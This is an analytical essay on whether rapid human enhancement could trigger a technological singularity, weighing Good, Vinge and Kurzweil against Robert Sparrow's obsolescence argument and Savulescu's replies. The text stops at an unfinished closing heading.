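# Would rapid progress in human enhancement lead to a technological singularity?

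## What a singularity is, and how human enhancement might lead to one

Human enhancement means raising a person's capacities above that person's own normal level, or above the normal level for the species, through genes, drugs, implants or tools. A technological singularity is a point at which technological change becomes so fast that earlier patterns of history no longer apply. Enhancement might lead to a singularity because people invent the technologies of enhancement. People with enhanced minds might invent better ones sooner, and the people who used those might do better still. Writers on the subject disagree about whether this process would keep accelerating, gradually stop or continue at a fast but steady pace. They disagree partly because they have used "singularity" to mean at least four different things.

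### What counts as enhancement

Philosophers who write on the ethics of enhancement usually define it more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) limits it to biomedical interventions that improve a person's form or functioning beyond what health requires. Whether a technology counts as enhancement therefore depends on how it is used. Surgery that strengthens an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive advantage. The definition excludes electronic and robotic tools because the ethical debates have centred on changes to bodies and brains, although the boundary is blurry (caffeine is a drug, but drinking coffee is a social custom).

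External tools should count as human enhancement when the question is whether enhancement could cause a singularity. A device that makes its user a better thinker has the same effect on the pace of invention whether it is implanted or sits on a desk. In *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), Bostrom and Sandberg include both kinds of device, defining cognitive enhancement as anything that extends the mind's core capacities by improving the internal or external systems a person uses to process information.

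The main kinds of human enhancement are genetic enhancement, drugs, implants and external tools. Genetic enhancement includes embryo selection, in which parents using in vitro fertilisation choose which embryo to implant based on genetic predictions of its traits, and editing, in which technicians alter the embryo's DNA. Drugs might improve memory or reduce the need for sleep. Implants connect electronics to the nervous system. A cochlear implant does this to treat deafness, but a similar link might one day give healthy people abilities that nobody now has. External tools range from powered exoskeletons to computers. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) discusses examples of every kind in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, and his view of how fast they might improve will be important later in this report.

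Enhancement can help produce further enhancement only where it improves the abilities used in research. In practice, this means cognitive enhancement, perhaps with some help from longer working lives. Many other enhancements are irrelevant to a singularity. Growth hormone adds height and steroids add strength, but neither makes people better at developing new enhancements.

### Four meanings of "singularity"

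The oldest of the four meanings is ever-accelerating change. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his late colleague, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) spent one sentence on a conversation the two had about the accelerating progress of technology. This progress, he wrote, seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on as before. Later writers have attributed the words to von Neumann, but they are Ulam's account of the conversation and do not mention superhuman minds.

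The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, turned the same observation into a law. He claims that evolution, whether of organisms or of machines, uses the products of one stage to make the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each equal span of time. He adds a second feedback, in which people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and this raises the rate of exponential growth itself. Kurzweil allows that any single method eventually exhausts its potential, but he expects another to take over when it does.

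Kurzweil's main evidence comes from computing. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The machines belonged to five successive technologies, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He judged that the rate of progress in technology as a whole was doubling about once a decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the starting rate do add up to 20,460 years. The ten-year doubling is much less secure than the arithmetic, because it is Kurzweil's estimate of how quickly one fundamental change of approach has followed another, whereas speed per dollar can be measured. Sparrow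 is among those who doubt that a trend in computer hardware can represent technology in general.

The word came to mean a limit on foresight with *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. He reported that writers of "hard" science fiction, who work out in detail what technology might do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their grandest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now found that careful extrapolation led to the unknowable in the near future. In Vinge's view, they could not see further because minds greater than human would arrive. He thought that von Neumann had considered only ordinary progress, which by itself would produce an excess of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

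Kurzweil disagrees that the singularity is a limit on prediction. He thinks that people can already say meaningful things about life after it, and that they will understand more as they merge with their technology. This matters for enhancement because how far ahead forecasters can predict depends on how intelligent they are. If they become more intelligent along with everyone else, they may find the future about as predictable as forecasters do now, and the singularity, in this sense, would exist only for people who were not enhanced.

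The third meaning is an intelligence explosion, a term that comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine would be a much better designer than the people who designed it. It should therefore be able to design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good concluded that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

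The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calls Good's argument perhaps the best-known form of the idea, and disputes it. As it stands, the argument establishes that each machine is better than the last, but not how much better or how long each one takes to design. The mechanism also doesn't require machines. David Chalmers (2012), in *The singularity*, describes a process in which each generation of "intelligent systems" creates more intelligent systems, and people who enhance people would fit that description.

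The last kind is the finite-time singularity, a mathematical term for a quantity that grows without bound as it approaches a definite date. Exponential growth never does this, however fast it is. For example, two quantities might both start at 1 and double in the first ten years. The first keeps doubling every ten years, while the second takes five years to double again, then two and a half, and so on.

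| Year | Doubling every ten years | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 19.9 | 4.0 | 200 |
| 20 | 4 | no finite value |
| 100 | 1,024 | no finite value |

After *t* years the first quantity equals 2^(*t*/10), which is finite for every *t*. The second equals 20/(20 − *t*). Its doubling times of 10, 5, 2.5, … years add up to 20, so it doubles infinitely many times before year 20. The two differ because the first grows at a constant rate of about 7% a year, while the second's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its size, from 5% a year at size 1 to 10% at size 2 and 100% at size 20. Mathematicians call the second pattern hyperbolic growth.

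How fast intelligence would grow depends heavily on the shape of the growth curve. Thorstad points out that at an exponential 2% a year, intelligence would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In a hyperbolic model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in under 18 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. No physical quantity can reach infinity, so a model with a finite-time singularity must stop fitting by the date of that singularity. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve that reached an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

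Kurzweil describes growth upon growth, but he writes that growth rates will remain finite, though extraordinarily large, and that the break in history will look like a break only to people with present-day minds. The impossibility of infinite quantities is therefore no objection to a technological singularity, because the claim about a break in history doesn't require them. But an exponential trend doesn't establish that claim either. Much depends on the rate of growth and how long it lasts.

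### From enhancement to a singularity

People who talk of creating superhuman intelligence are usually imagining an artificial intelligence project, as Vinge remarked. He himself counted four routes:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so close that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent;
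- biological science that improves the natural human intellect.

Close human-computer links and improved biology are both forms of human enhancement. The network route is a borderline case, because the users are part of the entity that would become superhumanly intelligent. Vinge called reaching superhuman intelligence through people and their tools "intelligence amplification", and thought it was very likely easier than building a separate AI. He expected every route except the biological one to depend largely on computer hardware. Mostly because hardware was improving steadily, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That reasoning does not support the biological route, which needs separate evidence.

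Kurzweil illustrates how enhancement could lead to further enhancement by imagining a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than scientists today and, because their brains are mostly nonbiological, a thousand times faster. One year of their work would be like a millennium. They would find ways to become more intelligent still, and once they were a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, an hour would bring a century of progress. A year at a thousand times normal speed is a thousand years, and an hour at a million times normal speed is about 114 years, so both figures come from speed alone and don't count any gain from greater intelligence.

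Vinge called minds that are merely fast "weakly superhuman". He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight, and he thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from considering minds of a different quality. An enhancement might therefore improve either the speed or the quality of a mind without improving the other.

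With people in the place of machines, Good's reasoning turns into an argument with four premises:

1. Enhancement makes people more intelligent, in respects that matter for research.
2. More intelligent people improve the technologies of enhancement faster.
3. The improved technologies produce people who are more intelligent again, and who bring about the next improvement faster still, through many rounds.
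4. Nothing slows the process much, or stops it, until intelligence is far beyond the present human range.

If all four are true, there will be an intelligence explosion among enhanced people, and their inventions will bring a technological singularity. (Enhanced people might also cause one at a remove, by building Good's machine. That would be an explosion of machine intelligence, with enhancement as the fuse.)

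Premise 1 is harder to establish for people than for machines. Good defined his machine as better than every human at every intellectual task, including machine design, and the next step followed from that definition. But a drug or a set of genes must actually improve how the brain works, in a way that helps researchers do research. The evidence is in "Genetic enhancement: delays, gains and limits" and "Drugs, brain implants and computer tools".

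Vinge offered an analogy for premise 2. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, whereas humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds superior to ours might outpace us in the same way. The analogy makes it believable that a very large increase in intelligence speeds up invention, but it is little evidence about small increases, and the first enhancements would presumably be small. "When greater intelligence speeds up its own growth" examines premise 2 using models of how much extra progress a given gain in intelligence produces.

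Premise 3 adds the question of cycle time, which is how long an improvement takes to help produce the next one. Cycle times might differ widely between an edited embryo, which must first grow up, and a researcher's software. The sections on genetic enhancement and on drugs, implants and tools therefore bear on both premises 1 and 3.

The argument depends most on premise 4, and even believers in a singularity qualify it. Chalmers predicts superintelligent systems within centuries "unless certain specific defeating conditions obtain". Vinge described how his own forecast might fail. If nobody managed to automate the design work that further hardware improvements require, performance would level off, and the world would get a golden age that was also an end of progress. Thorstad's population example also shows that decades of accelerating growth do not guarantee more of it. The growth models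 in "When greater intelligence speeds up its own growth" test this premise too, and the section on genetic enhancement considers biological limits. One can also reject the conclusion and still expect enhancement to improve quickly for a long time, as Sparrow does (see "Rapid progress without a singularity: Robert Sparrow's assumption").

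## Rapid progress without a singularity: Robert Sparrow's assumption

Sparrow assumes that human enhancement will keep improving, about as fast as consumer electronics, without causing a singularity. He needs this assumption for an argument against certain enhancements, which works only if progress is neither too slow nor too fast. Within months of buying a phone or camera, people can buy a better one, and he asks what life would be like if the same were true of bodies and brains. He thinks that people would spend most of their lives outclassed by those born a little later. He therefore thinks it might be rational to prefer that some enhancements were not available to anybody.

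### The "enhanced rat race"

Advocates of enhancement rely on further progress, because most of the technologies they discuss cannot yet do what they hope for. Sparrow therefore assumes that significant enhancement will become possible in the not-too-distant future, and that the technologies will improve rapidly and continuously. By "rapidly" he means that a state-of-the-art enhancement will look clunky within five years and embarrassingly out of date within ten, by which time it may have stopped working because the companies and services that supported it no longer exist.

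People could avoid this by replacing old enhancements with new ones. Someone with a powered exoskeleton can buy a better one, and someone who takes a drug to reduce the need for sleep can perhaps switch to a better drug. But Sparrow thinks some of the most powerful enhancements will be impossible to update. Genetic selection and editing happen at the embryo stage, so each person gets one chance. Implants in the nervous system may have to go in during early childhood, while the brain can still learn to use them. Audiologists recommend cochlear implants for deaf children as early as possible for this reason. Surgery on adults can leave scar tissue or damage nerves that the next device would need. Some drugs cause dependence, or make the body respond less to the drugs that replace them.

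Money may be an obstacle too. The price of a given feature in consumer electronics usually falls, but the price of the newest equipment stays about the same. A person who spent everything on one state-of-the-art enhancement might therefore never afford another. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to update everyone's enhancements every few years.

Suppose that every child receives the best genetic enhancement available at conception, and that people compete for jobs between the ages of 20 and 65. A 20-year-old's enhancement is more than 20 years old, but nobody else in the labour market has a newer one. By 25, that person is competing against newcomers whose enhancements are five years more advanced, and by 30 against newcomers who are ten years ahead. By Sparrow's benchmark, this person would be obsolete for the remaining 35 years of a 45-year career. Sparrow estimates that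 the period in which people are at their peak relative to others, now perhaps 20 to 30 years, would shrink to two or three years in their early twenties.

Younger rivals would then shut people out of the best jobs and positions of responsibility from an early age. Some people might even end up worse off than if they had no enhancement. Sparrow imagines someone who never learned to read, because a neural implant gave direct access to the internet, and whose implant fails after its manufacturer goes out of business. He also expects psychological harm from regret at not having waited for something better and envy of those who have it. Even someone who wanted a better memory for its own sake, just to remember more, would still lose out to rivals with even better memories. Sparrow sees this as a collective action problem, in which each person does best by taking the enhancement if it is available,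 but everyone might prefer that it were not. He does not recommend banning any particular enhancement.

Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's child*, applies the argument to gene editing. Children conceived in 2035 would have significantly better enhancements than children conceived in 2030, and those conceived in 2040 better ones still. He adds that this would make people more like products, because going out of date is what happens to things.

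Other writers doubted that enhancement would make anyone obsolete. Zuk, Kostick and Lázaro-Muñoz (2019) titled their commentary *Could Genetic Enhancement Really Lead to Obsolescence?* In *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, Savulescu quotes other commentators, Riddle and Butler, who accept that particular aspects of a person might be obsolete relative to some outside purpose. But they argue that it makes no sense to call the person obsolete, because a person's moral status doesn't depend on serving any such purpose.

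Sparrow partly anticipated this objection. He accepts that people are more than their genes and will go on choosing their own ends, and claims only that they would become the type of thing that can go out of date. Riddle and Butler still have a good objection to the claim that people would become products. Their objection is weaker against the argument about competition, because an employer can prefer to hire from a newer cohort without any view about what people are for.

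### Slow, finite, continuing and runaway progress

Sparrow distinguishes four ways enhancement might develop. Progress might be slow, stop, continue rapidly, or accelerate until it produces a singularity. He thinks obsolescence is a serious concern only if progress continues rapidly.

If progress is slow, obsolescence will feel much like ordinary ageing. Sparrow compares slow progress in enhancement to psychiatry, where he says significant improvements have recently taken decades. At that pace, a person might benefit for three or four decades before younger people clearly surpassed them, by which time the person in the example above would be 50 or 60. Older people already find that their abilities decline and their skills become outdated, and Sparrow thinks they might accept this much obsolescence in exchange for enhancement.

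If progress ends, nobody can surpass the people who receive the final version. People with earlier versions will stay behind for life, but later cohorts will escape that loss. Sparrow points out that medical treatment already has such an end point. Better treatments may replace a cure, but they do not make the cured person's health out of date. He believes that enhancement has no such end point in the near future. He writes that any one trait of a biological organism must have a limit, but some other trait could probably still be improved, and any ultimate limit is likely to be many decades away.

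He gives no evidence for that estimate, though his argument doesn't depend on progress lasting forever. Another 45 years would be enough for someone who starts work at 20 to fall further behind later cohorts throughout their career. A greater difficulty is that improvements in other traits may not help people compete. If memory had reached its limit, a later cohort that lived longer but remembered no better would have no advantage in a job that depended on memory.

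Writers on the singularity generally expect it to end scarcity, and Sparrow allows that people in such a society might compete less. Acceleration by itself would make obsolescence worse, since each enhancement would be out of date in months or days, so any relief would have to come from abundance. Sparrow argues elsewhere in the article that once people have met their basic material needs, they care as much about their position relative to others as about their absolute wealth, or more, though he notes that economists still dispute how income relates to happiness. If he is right, people with obsolete enhancements could still be unhappy amid plenty. A singularity would therefore make his conclusion uncertain but would not refute it.

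The boundary between rapid and runaway progress is less clear than Sparrow's comparison with electronics suggests. In its popular form, Moore's law holds that the number of transistors on a chip of a given size doubles every two years. At that rate, the number grows about 5.7 times in five years, 32 times in ten and nearly six million times over a 45-year career. If human intelligence improved at that rate from one cohort to the next, history would change radically even if the doubling time never shortened.

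Sparrow's assumption makes more sense if the comparison is about how often better versions appear rather than how much better they are. Suppose that a new version arrived every five years and improved on the last by 10%. The total gain over 45 years would be a factor of about 2.4. That is large but far smaller than the growth of computing power, and a 10% advantage could still decide who gets a job. Enhancements can therefore go out of date quickly even if the abilities they provide grow slowly.

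### Three reasons for doubting a singularity

Sparrow objects to an argument he attributes to Kurzweil and others. They infer from the success of Moore's law that technological progress in general is exponential, and conclude that the rate of change will at some point be effectively infinite. Since Kurzweil himself expects growth rates to stay finite, the dispute is about whether growth will be fast enough, for long enough, to break with earlier history.

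Sparrow warns first against assuming that a trend will continue. He imagines philosophers born during nearly three centuries of peace under China's Ming dynasty, who look forward to a future without war. The warning is fair, but it applies to every forecast that extends a trend, including a forecast of rapid and continuing enhancement. To decide between such forecasts, we need some account of what drives the trend and what might stop it. Kurzweil's account is that each generation of technology helps people build the next. Sparrow's example gives no reason to think that this process will stop at any particular point.

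He then lists four measures of technological progress that he says have not grown exponentially: software speed, cancer survival rates, the discovery of new antibiotics and fusion power production. Sparrow cites no data for them, and they are not equally good tests. A survival rate cannot exceed 100%, so a rate of 60% could never double, however good the treatments became. Software speed is hard to separate from the speed of the hardware it runs on. Antibiotics and fusion are better examples because their measures do not rule out a long period of exponential growth.

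If he is right about even those two, the trend in computer chips does not hold for technology in general. This weakens Kurzweil's claim about the progress of technology as a whole. It is much less of a problem for Good's intelligence explosion, which requires very fast improvement only in the technology that makes minds more intelligent. That could happen even if antibiotics and fusion made no progress.

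The examples may be stronger evidence against Sparrow's own assumption. Gene editing, drugs and implants all have to work in living bodies, so they might progress more like cancer treatments than like phones. Enhancements would then improve slowly, and people would have little reason to fear becoming obsolete.

Sparrow's other reason is that many engineers, computer scientists, entrepreneurs and "futurists" write about the singularity, but far fewer professional historians, sociologists or economists predict it. This is only indirect evidence about whether a singularity will happen. It would be stronger if members of those professions had examined the forecasts and rejected them. Sparrow cites no survey of their opinions, and historians seldom publish forecasts of any kind, so their silence is hard to interpret.

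The historian Michael Bess holds a view close to Sparrow's. In *Artificial Intelligence, Bioenhancement, and the Singularity* (2016), he argues that enthusiasts like Kurzweil are probably mistaken to expect progress to follow an exponential curve indefinitely, but he accepts that innovation in genetics, nanotechnology and AI has accelerated in recent decades. He points to the institutions that societies have built to produce innovation and the people who work in them. Science, engineering and technology employed 0.03% of the American workforce in 1850, 1.1% in 1950 and 4.2% in 2001.

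Those figures describe the effort that goes into invention, which may grow faster than the results. They also help explain why past acceleration might not last. The share of workers who are scientists, engineers or technicians grew by about 3.7% a year in the first period and about 2.7% a year in the second, and from its 2001 level it could grow only about 24-fold before it included every worker. If this growth accounts for much of the acceleration, continued acceleration would eventually need another source, such as a larger population or the more capable researchers that cognitive enhancement might provide.

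None of Sparrow's three reasons deals with that possibility. They count against extrapolating from computer chips to technology in general, but people with enhanced minds might speed up the development of enhancement whether or not Moore's law held. He comes closer in a note to *Yesterday's Child* (2019), where he acknowledges that science tends to accelerate because it builds on earlier results, and that more scientists are working than ever before. He is still inclined to doubt that the rate of progress grows exponentially, but he doesn't explain why the acceleration should be less than exponential.

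### Is rapid and continuing progress the most plausible case?

Sparrow calls rapid and continuing progress without a singularity "the most plausible scenario if enhancement is to arrive at all". He reasons that the technologies have so far to go that only rapid progress could make significant enhancement possible, but he does not predict that it will arrive. In 2019 he wrote more cautiously that progress would have to be relatively rapid for genetic enhancement to become viable in the next couple of decades.

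Specifying a date makes a considerable difference. Suppose that useful enhancement required 100 further advances of equal size. Researchers would finish in 20 years if they made five a year, and in a century if they made one a year. The arrival of enhancement within 20 years would therefore be strong evidence of rapid progress, whereas its arrival at some unspecified date would provide very little evidence about the pace. The 2019 claim is therefore reasonable, while "at all" in the 2015 claim is too strong.

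Rapid progress before enhancement arrives doesn't guarantee rapid progress afterwards. Sparrow describes two obstacles that long held back human genetic modification. Scientists could not control where in the genome new DNA went, and they knew very little about which genes produce desirable traits. The gene-editing system CRISPR mostly removed the first obstacle within a few years but did nothing to remove the second. Knowledge of the relevant genes might grow quickly for a time, or in one burst, or hardly at all.

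Bess expects this kind of uneven change. He thinks enhancement will probably transform society "in untidy increments and jumps" over many decades through the middle of this century. Like Sparrow, he predicts that rising standards of normal performance will force people to keep up, but he imagines them doing so through constant upgrades, whereas Sparrow worries more about people who cannot upgrade. Jumps would also make Sparrow's rat race uneven. Children conceived between the same two jumps would have similar enhancements, and those conceived just before a jump would have the most to regret.

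It also takes a long time to find out whether a genetic enhancement has worked, which Sparrow counts among the practical barriers. To learn how an edit affects adult intelligence, researchers have to wait for the children to grow up, so they cannot use what they learn from one version to design another that appears five years later. They might rely on genetic predictions or childhood tests instead, at the risk of choosing changes that turn out badly. Schaefer (2019), in *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement*, expects slow and steady progress partly because of this delay, and Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, notes that enhancement technologies are not yet improving rapidly.

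But slow results also make a runaway less likely, which supports the other half of Sparrow's assumption. A child with an enhanced mind can't help design better enhancements until they have grown up and trained as a researcher, perhaps 25 years after conception. Even if a new version appeared every five years, people with older enhancements or none would design the five versions that came after it. Genetic enhancement might therefore improve quickly for a while with almost none of the feedback that an intelligence explosion requires. This is a better reason to expect rapid progress without a singularity than any of the three that Sparrow gives.

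It applies mainly to enhancements given to embryos or young children. An adult researcher can use a new drug or computer tool at once, so the feedback could be much faster. Drugs and tools are also usually the easiest enhancements to update. Sparrow's fear of obsolescence and the hope (or fear) of a runaway therefore tend to concern different technologies. The exception is an implant that an adult can receive only once, since it might help with research immediately but be impossible to replace.

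### Forecast or condition

Sparrow's commentators have generally read him as supposing rapid progress, not predicting it. Zuk and colleagues say he supposes it for the sake of argument. Savulescu calls it an "empirical speculation" from which Sparrow takes care to distance himself, and Schaefer says that Sparrow is arguing from the assumptions of enhancement's futurist supporters.

The notes to *Yesterday's Child* support this reading. Sparrow writes that discussing enhancement doesn't mean he considers it a realistic possibility, given what geneticists now know. He observes that most scientific progress is gradual, which suggests that meaningful genetic enhancement is many decades away, if it ever comes. He grants the premise of rapid progress to carry out an "immanent critique", criticising a position by working out the consequences of its own premises.

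Advocates of genetic enhancement then face a dilemma. If progress is rapid, each cohort of enhanced children will soon be obsolete. If it is slow, there is little urgency in debating the ethics of enhancement now, as Sparrow points out. Advocates could escape the dilemma without assuming a singularity, by arguing either that enhancement will arrive soon and then level off or that small, slow gains are worth having and preparing for.

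In 2015 Sparrow made a stronger claim, a conditional forecast that rapid progress was the most plausible scenario if enhancement arrived. The 2019 argument is better because it doesn't depend on that forecast, since he never compared the likelihood of rapid progress with that of slow progress or an early halt.

Sparrow takes the premise of rapid and continuing progress from the people he is criticising, but the assumption that there will be no singularity is his own, and Kurzweil would reject it. To criticise Kurzweil on Kurzweil's own premises, Sparrow would also have to grant accelerating progress, and he admits that competition might then decline. His argument is most effective against philosophers who expect enhancement to keep improving quickly but do not expect a singularity.

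Sparrow assumes that enhancement will improve without a singularity because claims about amazing future powers permit unrestrained speculation about possible harms. He writes that this is the problem for his purposes, and he does not rest this part of the assumption on the three reasons for scepticism he lists beforehand.

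## Speculating about future powers and about possible harms

Sparrow complains that claims about "our amazing future technological powers license resort to untrammelled speculation" about the negative effects of technological progress. He doesn't say whether the speculation makes those effects look smaller or larger, and his complaint means something different in each case.

### Two readings of Sparrow's complaint

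Perhaps he has advocates of enhancement in mind. Whenever a critic describes a harm, an advocate can suppose a further power that removes it. If the critic says that old implants will stop working, the advocate can reply that future surgeons will replace them. If the critic says that people with old implants will lose their jobs, the advocate can reply that future machines will provide for them. An advocate who expects a singularity can always suppose another power, so the critic can never win the argument.

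Or he may have in mind people who worry about technology. If a singularity brought unlimited powers, those powers could do harm of any size that people can imagine. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, mention the extreme case of "Roko's basilisk", a future artificial intelligence with an incentive to torture everyone who knew about its development but didn't contribute to it. Such a harm is hard to dismiss by pointing out what machines can't do, since a singularity would presumably remove those limits.

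Sparrow's later remarks suggest that his complaint is about advocates. He allows that people might compete less in a "post-scarcity" society after a singularity, which would rescue them from the harm he has described. An earlier passage points the same way. Just after setting the singularity aside, he writes that slow progress would "also" call his argument into question. The "also" makes sense only if he thinks a singularity would weaken his argument, which it would do by rescuing people from harm. Extra harms would hardly weaken an argument that enhancement is harmful, although they might make the argument look fanciful.

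Both kinds of speculation distort the comparison of benefits and harms. A person can make any technology look good by imagining new powers only when listing its benefits, or bad by imagining them only when listing its harms.

### Rescuing people with obsolete enhancements

Suppose a woman born in 2040 received the best genetic memory enhancement available at the time. By Sparrow's benchmark, she would be obsolete at 30. An advocate of enhancement might propose helping her with free updates, abundance or moral enhancement. Each proposal is fair only if it relies on technology that Sparrow has already granted, or if the advocate acknowledges adding a new assumption.

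If she had enhanced herself with a drug or an external device, free updates would need no extra technology, but they would need a lot of money. A government that provided a new enhancement every five years of a 45-year career would pay for nine instead of one. But her enhancement is genetic, and Sparrow assumes that nobody can update genetic enhancements. The advocate could reply that if enhancement improves as fast as phones do, methods of altering adult brains ought to improve too. The advocate would then be assuming an additional power, though not an outlandish one, since Sparrow himself expects that people with old enhancements will be able to improve their abilities further by other means. But if she takes a memory drug at 30, her younger colleagues can take it too, and they will stay ahead of her unless it does less for people whose memories are already better.

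Abundance could be modest or extreme. In the modest version, enhanced workers produce more, and taxes pass some of the gain to people like her. This requires only political will, and Sparrow accepts that it might leave her better off, but he doubts that the will would exist. He writes that wealthy Californians already live about twice as long as poor people in sub-Saharan Africa, yet Californians are not concerned enough to do much about it. He adds that governments around the world have been cutting welfare programmes while technology advanced. The African comparison is weak evidence about what a country would do for its own citizens, because no government can tax both Californians and Africans. The welfare cuts are more relevant, but he gives no figures for them.

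Sparrow also overlooks that, in a democracy, obsolete workers could outvote the rest. By his benchmark, people are obsolete for 35 years of a 45-year career, so if every cohort were the same size, more than three-quarters of workers would be obsolete at any one time. He does fear that younger people would exclude them from political life, but the newest cohorts would have to take power away from a large majority to do so.

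She might benefit from other people's enhancements even without taxes. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, whom Sparrow discusses, argues that some enhancements, like telephones, become more valuable to each person as more people have them. Sparrow replies that obsolescence could reverse this effect. If different versions of an enhancement don't work together, hers becomes less valuable each time a colleague moves to a newer one. He also notes that people sometimes keep using an old technology because the first to adopt a better one would have nobody to use it with. These effects don't require extra technology, and they could help or hurt her depending on the enhancement.

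A post-scarcity society, the extreme version of abundance, clearly goes beyond what Sparrow has granted. Faster progress in memory enhancement doesn't give anyone a way to produce nearly everything at almost no cost. An advocate who defends the argument by appealing to post-scarcity has changed the scenario, which is the kind of move Sparrow seems to have been complaining about.

### Savulescu's charge

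Moral enhancement means using biotechnology to change people's moral behaviour or dispositions. If the newest cohort were more generous, it might share its gains with the people it surpassed. If those people were less prone to envy, they might mind less about being surpassed. Savulescu believes that worries about obsolescence stem mainly from envy, and that reducing envy would be better than stopping people from having longer or better lives. He suggests doing this through education and other social means, or potentially through moral enhancement.

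Savulescu recalls that Sparrow discussed moral enhancement in 2015, and thinks that he prompted the discussion himself as a reviewer. He complains that Sparrow quickly dismissed moral enhancement as infeasible. He writes that the dismissal "seems arbitrary and self-serving" if we are already considering massive genetic enhancement within ten years.

The principle behind this charge is sound. Sparrow calls it possible but very unlikely that moral enhancement would solve the problem. He points to the complexity of moral behaviour and of the sciences that might explain it, and quotes the philosopher Ingmar Persson and Savulescu himself admitting that moral enhancement worthy of the name is practically impossible at present and might remain so for a long time. But that admission is about the real world, and Sparrow supposes significant genetic enhancement for the sake of argument even though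 he doesn't think it is realistic at present either. He therefore can't exclude moral enhancement merely because nobody can do it yet.

His scenario leaves open whether moral enhancement is included. He assumes that "some or all" of the technologies he lists at the start of the article will make significant enhancement possible, and the list cites two works in which Persson and Savulescu argue for moral enhancement. The word "some" allows him to exclude moral enhancement, but he would still need a reason for excluding it in particular.

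Sparrow might have argued that moral enhancement is harder than cognitive enhancement. *Discussions on Human Enhancement Meet Science* (Żuradzki, Bystranowski and Dranseika 2025), a survey of the enhancement literature, mentions one experiment in which the hormone oxytocin increased trust and cooperation, and another which suggested that the altruism it promotes is "parochial" and "ethnocentric". A drug that made each cohort more generous to its own members would do nothing for the woman born in 2040, and might make her position worse. Two experiments with one hormone are weak evidence about what is possible in principle, but they do suggest that researchers would have to change a person's motives quite precisely. Intelligence is complicated too, however, and Sparrow never compares the difficulty of the two kinds of enhancement.

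Savulescu's charge is less fair in another respect, because Sparrow gives two objections that he thinks would apply even if moral enhancement were possible, and Savulescu answers neither.

One objection is that moral enhancement could end competition only if nearly everyone had it. Those who remained selfish could take advantage of the rest, so each person has a reason to refuse. Savulescu himself reports a similar point by another commentator, Chadwick, that more empathetic people might suffer more from other people's pain, leaving those without the enhancement better off. This is a good objection to the idea that moral enhancement would end competition, but it is weaker against the more modest hope that it would lead people to look after those who lose. A welfare state can tax selfish people too, as long as enough voters support it.

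The other objection is that moral enhancements could also become obsolete. Sparrow gives the example of bridge, which adults cannot enjoy if one player is a young child. Similarly, people with the newest moral enhancements might cooperate in ways that depend on everyone being equally trustworthy, and they would have a legitimate interest in keeping others out. He admits in a note that a perfectly moral person could never become obsolete, but he finds it at least as plausible that moral ability could keep improving along with intelligence.

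This is the weaker of his objections. People who cooperate closely among themselves can still support outsiders, and people of exceptional moral character would presumably want to. Sparrow is also speculating, which he objected to in discussions of the singularity. Nobody has evidence about the imagined rescue or the harm he imagines in response. He acknowledges that his remarks are "extremely speculative".

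Savulescu is therefore right that Sparrow cannot dismiss moral enhancement as infeasible while granting other enhancements that are equally out of reach. But Sparrow concludes only that it would be unwise to assume that moral enhancement will prevent the rat race, and that conclusion still holds. An advocate of moral enhancement would have to show that people would accept it and that it would make them generous to those who needed help.

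Savulescu offers better remedies that need no new technology. One is a legal limit on enhancement, such as a maximum life expectancy of 160 years. Once people reached the limit, progress would end and later cohorts could not surpass them. He has ethical doubts about this, because it would deny some people good years of life to spare others from comparison with them.

He also proposes a law against freezing embryos for long periods. In his example, doctors could edit an embryo now, and the resulting child, Jonny, would live to 160. If they froze the same embryo for ten years before editing it, Jonny would live to 320, so a Jonny edited now could reasonably complain that nobody waited. If long freezing were illegal, parents who waited ten years would have to use a different egg and sperm, and they would have a different child, Wilma. Jonny would never have existed if they had waited, so he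 loses nothing because they didn't. This neatly answers one kind of regret but does nothing about competition, since Wilma will still outperform Jonny.

### Is such speculation worthwhile?

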